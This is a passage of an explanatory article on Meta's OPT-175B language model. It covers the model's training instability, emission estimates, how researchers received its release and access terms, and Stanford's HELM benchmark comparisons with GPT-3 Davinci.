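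Training also became unstable, and at times the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, rose sharply. The engineers would then go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue with a lower learning rate. They also tightened the limit on the size of the gradients, the values used to adjust each parameter. At one point they replaced the training algorithm with a simpler one, but the model soon stopped improving and they switched back.

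One possible cause was the number format. The team stored the model's parameters in FP16, a 16-bit format that covers a narrow range of values. Very small gradients can round to zero, so the software multiplies the loss by a scaling factor to keep them within range. In OPT's training, this factor often collapsed towards zero when the loss rose. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, covers a much wider range at lower precision. According to Teague, not using it was an oversight, but Zhang left open in the talk how much difference it would have made.

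Sources disagree about how long the final training took. Lockwood counts 63 days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, but notes that Zhang's website says 56. He did not find the reason for the difference. The 33 days of ideal computation make up 52% to 59% of the training period, depending on the count. The rest went on stoppages, repeated work, and any time when the chips ran below 147 trillion operations per second, which the paper gives as a maximum.

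### The cost of development

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge most of this in a footnote. They estimate that total emissions, including trials, smaller models and downtime, are "roughly 2× higher". This most likely means twice the 75 tons, or 150 tons.

Even 150 tons may be too low. The eight smaller OPT models have a total of 120 billion parameters. If the team trained each one on 300 billion tokens as efficiently as OPT-175B, they would add 69% to the ideal run's 75 tons, or about 52 tons. That leaves only 23 of the 150 tons for false starts, repeated work and idle time. Repeated work and idle time in the final run alone could have exceeded that. Running 1,024 chips at full power would emit 127 tons in 56 days and 143 tons in 63 days. These are upper limits, because idle chips draw less power, but the final run's actual emissions must lie between the ideal 75 tons and these limits.

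Other projects suggest that a doubling is not unusual. Luccioni and colleagues attribute 37% of the BLOOM project's emissions from computing to the final model. The whole project therefore emitted 2.7 times as much as the final run, mostly because of intermediate models. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* cites research from 2025 in which additional training runs could account for at least half of a model's total footprint. Meta warned in its announcement of OPT that research and development can sometimes take ten times the resources of the final training.

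Manufacturing and idle equipment also add to the total. For BLOOM's final run, Luccioni and colleagues estimate 11.2 tons from making the hardware and 14.6 tons from keeping the machines switched on, in addition to the emissions from the power used for training. These roughly double the run's footprint, from 24.7 to 50.5 tons. Zhang and colleagues say such assessments should cover manufacturing and the later use of a model, but their comparison with GPT-3 includes neither.

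Comparing OPT's 150 tons with GPT-3's 500, a ratio of about 3.3, would be unfair to OPT because the 500 tons cover only GPT-3's final run. If OpenAI's trials and smaller models also doubled its emissions, the ratio would still be close to seven. It could be higher, since OpenAI, unlike Meta, had no published model of this size to copy. Patterson and colleagues note that developers rarely, if ever, report the full carbon footprint of creating a model, and their estimate for GPT-3 doesn't include it.

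## How did outside researchers receive OPT, and what did their tests find?

Researchers outside Meta mostly welcomed OPT in May 2022, and some expected the training logbook to prove more useful than the model itself. They objected mainly that OPT-175B came with conditions and that few groups had the hardware to run it. The broadest independent test, by Stanford researchers later that year, found OPT-175B the most accurate open model overall and put it in the same leading group as Davinci. The two models differed clearly on some tasks, and OPT-175B was worse at recalling facts.

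### The first reactions

Joelle Pineau, then managing director at Meta AI, argued for the release in the press. She told MIT Technology Review (in an article Martin reposted as *Meta has built a massive new language AI*) that outside scrutiny is an important part of research and that universities could not build models like OPT themselves. In IEEE Spectrum's *Meta's Challenge to OpenAI* (2022), she predicted that researchers would build translation systems and chatbots on OPT and "pull it apart" to find its flaws. She thought much work on bias and toxicity remained after Meta's own tests, and she wanted researchers outside closed laboratories to do it.

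Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington who often criticizes how companies develop language models, praised Meta's transparency. So did Thomas Wolf, chief scientist at Hugging Face, the company behind the volunteer project that later produced BLOOM. "The more open models the better," he said.

Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, told IEEE Spectrum that a model available only on request and under a non-commercial licence "falls short of truly open". But he called the logbook unprecedented as far as he knew, and he expected OPT-175B to help with some of EleutherAI's research.

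The paper justified the non-commercial licence by calling the technology premature for commercial use. Sameer Singh, who works on language models at the University of California, Irvine, suspected that such restrictions "have less to do with potential damage than claimed", according to UC Irvine's *Meta's Challenge to OpenAI*, an excerpt from the same article. He argued that keeping commercial rights may be the only way for a company to justify the expense of building and releasing a large model. Pineau acknowledged that many groups inside Meta wanted to use OPT-175B commercially, which is consistent with Singh's suspicion but doesn't prove it. Singh also favoured commercial access to at least the smaller models, because practical use exposes limitations that research may miss.

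Giansiracusa (2022), a mathematician at Bentley University, compared OpenAI's and Meta's policies in *In the Name of Openness*. He called GPT-3 "application open but research closed" because anyone could pay to build a product on it, but only OpenAI and Microsoft could inspect or modify the model. OPT-175B's licence roughly reversed this. Giansiracusa leaned towards Meta's policy because he thought nobody could keep such technology secret forever, so society would do better to study and regulate it. He also doubted that secrecy prevented much misuse, since OpenAI already sold text for as little as a penny per 10,000 words. OpenAI could cut off abusive customers, but it would face the same difficulties as any company that moderates content.

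He also relayed an objection from Stanford researchers to the word "democratizing" in the title of Meta's announcement. They argued that wide access is different from democratic control, which requires fair procedures for making decisions together. The release widened access, but Meta alone chose who could have OPT-175B and on what terms.

### The logbook

Singh thought information about the training process might prove more useful to researchers than the model. One reason, according to The Next Web (2022), is that published papers usually describe only the final model, so readers never learn what went wrong during training. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a practitioner named nharada called the logbook "the true secret sauce" because laboratories rarely publish the tricks that make large models train properly. Another commenter thought laboratories also underreport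 how often they change the training method partway through a run.

These changes led readers of the logbook to ask whether anyone could reproduce OPT-175B. One commenter replied that repeating the run exactly would be impossible unless Meta had recorded every detail of the computation and could replay it, but expected that Meta could easily train other models that performed about equally well. A group with enough money could use the paper, code and logbook to build a similar model, but it needed Meta to share the weights to study the model Meta had tested.

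The Partnership on AI's *Recommendations in Practice* quotes Pineau as hoping the release would "provide a model for transparency that others in AI can follow". The Partnership, a non-profit coalition that includes Meta, had advised researchers to disclose the computing resources behind their models.

### Who could run OPT-175B

Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence said he would love to use OPT-175B, but that "few research labs actually have the infrastructure to run this model". *GPT-Free*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, repeated his objection. But Pineau had spoken of "a relatively modest compute budget", and Meta had announced that 16 V100 chips were enough to run the model.

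Meta's figure is plausible. At two bytes per parameter, 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes. Sixteen of the larger V100s, with 32 gigabytes of memory each, hold 512 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the calculations. But 16 of these chips usually require two specialised servers with a fast connection between them, which many university groups didn't have.

Fine-tuning needs far more memory than running the model, because the software must also store gradients and other values for each parameter. A common method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 2.8 terabytes for OPT-175B, which would fill about 88 of the larger V100s. Pineau's and Sap's statements are compatible, because running the model took far less hardware than training it but was still beyond most laboratories, and fine-tuning it was harder still.

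For researchers who only wanted a model's answers, OpenAI's API was usually cheaper than running OPT-175B, which was worth the effort mainly for those who needed the weights. The smaller OPT models partly answered Sap's objection, since the 6.7-billion-parameter version takes up about 13 gigabytes and fits on a single chip. However, findings about that model might not hold for OPT-175B, which is 26 times its size.

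### What the access figures show

According to Meta, more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for access to OPT-175B by 26 July 2022. Meta had by then granted access to 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial research laboratories.

Meta didn't publish the number of rejections, so its approval rate can't be calculated. The 668 entities admitted are about 15% of the 4,500 requests, but the request count includes both individuals and institutions. Ten applicants from one university might therefore add ten to the requests and only one to the admissions. Meta was also admitting applicants in stages, and some of the others may still have been waiting.

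By these figures, the release did reach well beyond a few wealthy companies. But Meta's screening favoured established researchers, which was in tension with its promise to increase "the diversity of voices" in debates about the ethics of language models. A journalist or an independent critic could apply but would have had a weaker claim to early access.

Meta listed the applicants' interests, which included protein design, translation between languages with little written text, proofs in mathematical logic, content moderation and bias in survey interviews. These were plans, so the list is evidence of demand but not of results.

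The licence did not allow even successful applicants to test OPT-175B in a commercial product, where Singh expected practical weaknesses to show. They could examine every parameter, but without the assembled training corpus they could not search for the source of a behaviour. For example, the Stanford researchers found that OPT-175B could reproduce long passages of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*, a children's book. With the corpus, an outsider could have counted the copies of the book and checked whether repetition explained the memorisation.

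### The Stanford tests

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), tested 30 language models from 12 organisations, including OPT-175B and Davinci. The main weakness of the OPT paper's comparison was that it mostly compared Meta's results with scores OpenAI had published. The Stanford team removed this weakness by running both models itself, with the same prompts and usually five worked examples. It used the same examples for every question in a test, whereas OpenAI had often chosen new ones for each question.

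The main part of HELM has 16 tests, which cover question answering, document search, summarising, judging the sentiment of reviews, detecting toxic comments and sorting other texts into categories. Liang and colleagues ranked the models by how often each one beat another model on the same test. An average model would win half of these comparisons.

OPT-175B was the most accurate of the ten models they classed as open. OPT-175B and Davinci were both among the ten most accurate models overall, each of which won at least about 55% of its comparisons. These results, on tasks that Meta had not selected, support the claim that the two were broadly comparable. Individual results varied more. Some entries in the table are limits inferred from the models' ranking.

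| Test | What it measures | OPT-175B | Davinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Overlap between the model's news summary and a human one (ROUGE-2 score) | 15.6 | 14 or less |
| Synthetic reasoning | Artificial reasoning problems in ordinary English | 29.4% | 29.4% or less |
| WikiFact | Recall of specific facts, such as who invented something | 30% or less | Above 30% |
| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | 50.2% | 53.2% or less |

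The XSUM result is particularly useful because the OPT paper had no scores for summarising. OPT-175B came second of all the models, behind a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia. However, Liang and colleagues found that automatic scores for summaries largely did not reflect the differences in quality they noticed themselves.

OPT-175B was weak on knowledge. Another open model beat it by about 10 points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from anatomy to law. Open models in general trailed the best restricted ones by more than 5 points on MMLU and on questions that a model must answer from memory. On WikiFact, Davinci was one of only four models to score above 30%. The tests don't show why OPT was weak here, but its smaller training corpus, with a large share of Reddit conversation, is one possible explanation.

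### Toxic language

The HELM results also complicate Meta's finding that OPT-175B recognised hate speech much better than Davinci. On CivilComments, neither model did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it stayed correct after small changes to the text, such as typing errors, OPT-175B's accuracy fell from 51.3% to 8.8% on comments that mentioned Black people and from 50.8% to 24.3% on comments that mentioned White people. BLOOM scored about 61% on the full CivilComments test, although OPT-175B was more accurate across HELM as a whole. Meta's hate speech result may therefore depend on the dataset and prompts it used.

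The second finding was that OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than Davinci. Liang and colleagues used the same collection of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts, and found signs of the opposite. On toxic prompts, Davinci was among the models whose continuations were toxic at least 10% of the time, and OPT-175B was not. On harmless prompts, Davinci had the highest rate of any model, at 3.4%.

Davinci was nevertheless one of the less toxic models on HELM's main tests. On BOLD, another set of prompts, the 66-billion-parameter OPT model was the only one with a toxicity rate of at least 1%. The Meta and HELM teams may have got different results because they generated or scored the text differently, or because OpenAI had changed Davinci between the tests. Meta's result therefore doesn't establish which model was more toxic in general.

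### How much the prompt mattered

HELM gave every model the same prompts, but the same prompt can suit one model better than another. The researchers tried three ways of asking multiple-choice questions:

- Separate: the model sees one answer at a time, as in Meta's tests.
- Separate and calibrated: the same, but with the adjustment for common phrases that OpenAI used on ARC.
- Joint: the model sees all the answers together, as in an exam, and picks one.

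| OPT-175B's accuracy | Separate | Separate and calibrated | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 79.1% | 54.8% | 30.2% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 44.6% | 58.6% | 30.9% |

Guessing among the four answers would score 25%, so OPT-175B looked like one of the best models on HellaSwag in the first format and almost incapable of the task in the third. The joint format was also its worst on MMLU. Liang and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had further trained to follow instructions. It scored 69.6% on OpenBookQA in the joint format but slightly less than OPT-175B in the calibrated one, so the ranking of the two depends almost entirely on the question format.

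Meta probably made this adjustment in its own OpenBookQA test, because its zero-shot score for OPT-175B was 58.4%, almost the same as HELM's calibrated result and far above the uncalibrated one. Different scoring is therefore unlikely to explain why OPT-175B came so close to GPT-3's 57.6%.

Davinci was sensitive to the choice of worked examples. In a test where the model reads a passage before answering, it scored .376, .611 and .636 out of 1 with three different sets of examples. Most models varied by less than .03 on a typical test. A gap of a few points between OPT-175B and Davinci on a single task is therefore weak evidence that either model is better.

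HELM is better evidence for the performance claim than for the claim about research access. HELM tested every model only by sending it text and recording the output and its probabilities, which an API also allows. The open weights helped mainly with cost. The team spent $38,001 on commercial APIs and about 19,500 chip-hours on the open models, and left commercial models out of some additional experiments because of the price.

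### Why users found it worse than GPT-3

Despite these results, many practitioners complained that OPT-175B was much worse than GPT-3 in everyday use. Part of the explanation is that by 2022 "GPT-3" could also mean text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. In HELM, text-davinci-002 won more than 90% of its comparisons with other models and had the highest MMLU score, 57.0%. On the synthetic reasoning problems it scored 65.1%, more than twice OPT-175B's 29.4%.

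A user who compared OPT-175B with this newer model would rightly have found OPT-175B far behind, but Zhang and colleagues had claimed only to match the original GPT-3. The complaint may also reflect a real weakness that multiple-choice tests don't show. Zhang and colleagues had warned of two faults that users notice immediately: OPT-175B handled direct instructions badly and often repeated itself.

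### After LLaMA

In February 2023, within ten months of OPT's release, Meta released LLaMA, a family of models that Fortune (2023) described as more advanced than OPT-175B. The LLaMA paper reported that a version with 13 billion parameters beat the original GPT-3 on most tests, despite being less than a tenth of its size. Meta had trained this version on 1 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as it used for OPT-175B. Researchers no longer needed a 175-billion-parameter model to match the original GPT-3, and because the smaller model could run on a single chip, Sap's objection about hardware became much weaker.

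Researchers outside OpenAI can no longer repeat the direct comparison with Davinci, because the company retired the original Davinci in January 2024. Liang and colleagues published all their prompts and the models' responses, so others can recheck the scoring of their tests. Hugging Face still hosted the 66-billion-parameter OPT model in August 2026, with instructions on Zhang and colleagues' model page for running it with recent software.

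The logbook is also still used as a record of what large training runs involve. The course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* quote it to teach students what idle machines cost, and Lockwood's *OPT-175B* draws on Meta's training records to estimate how much of the time the machines did useful work.
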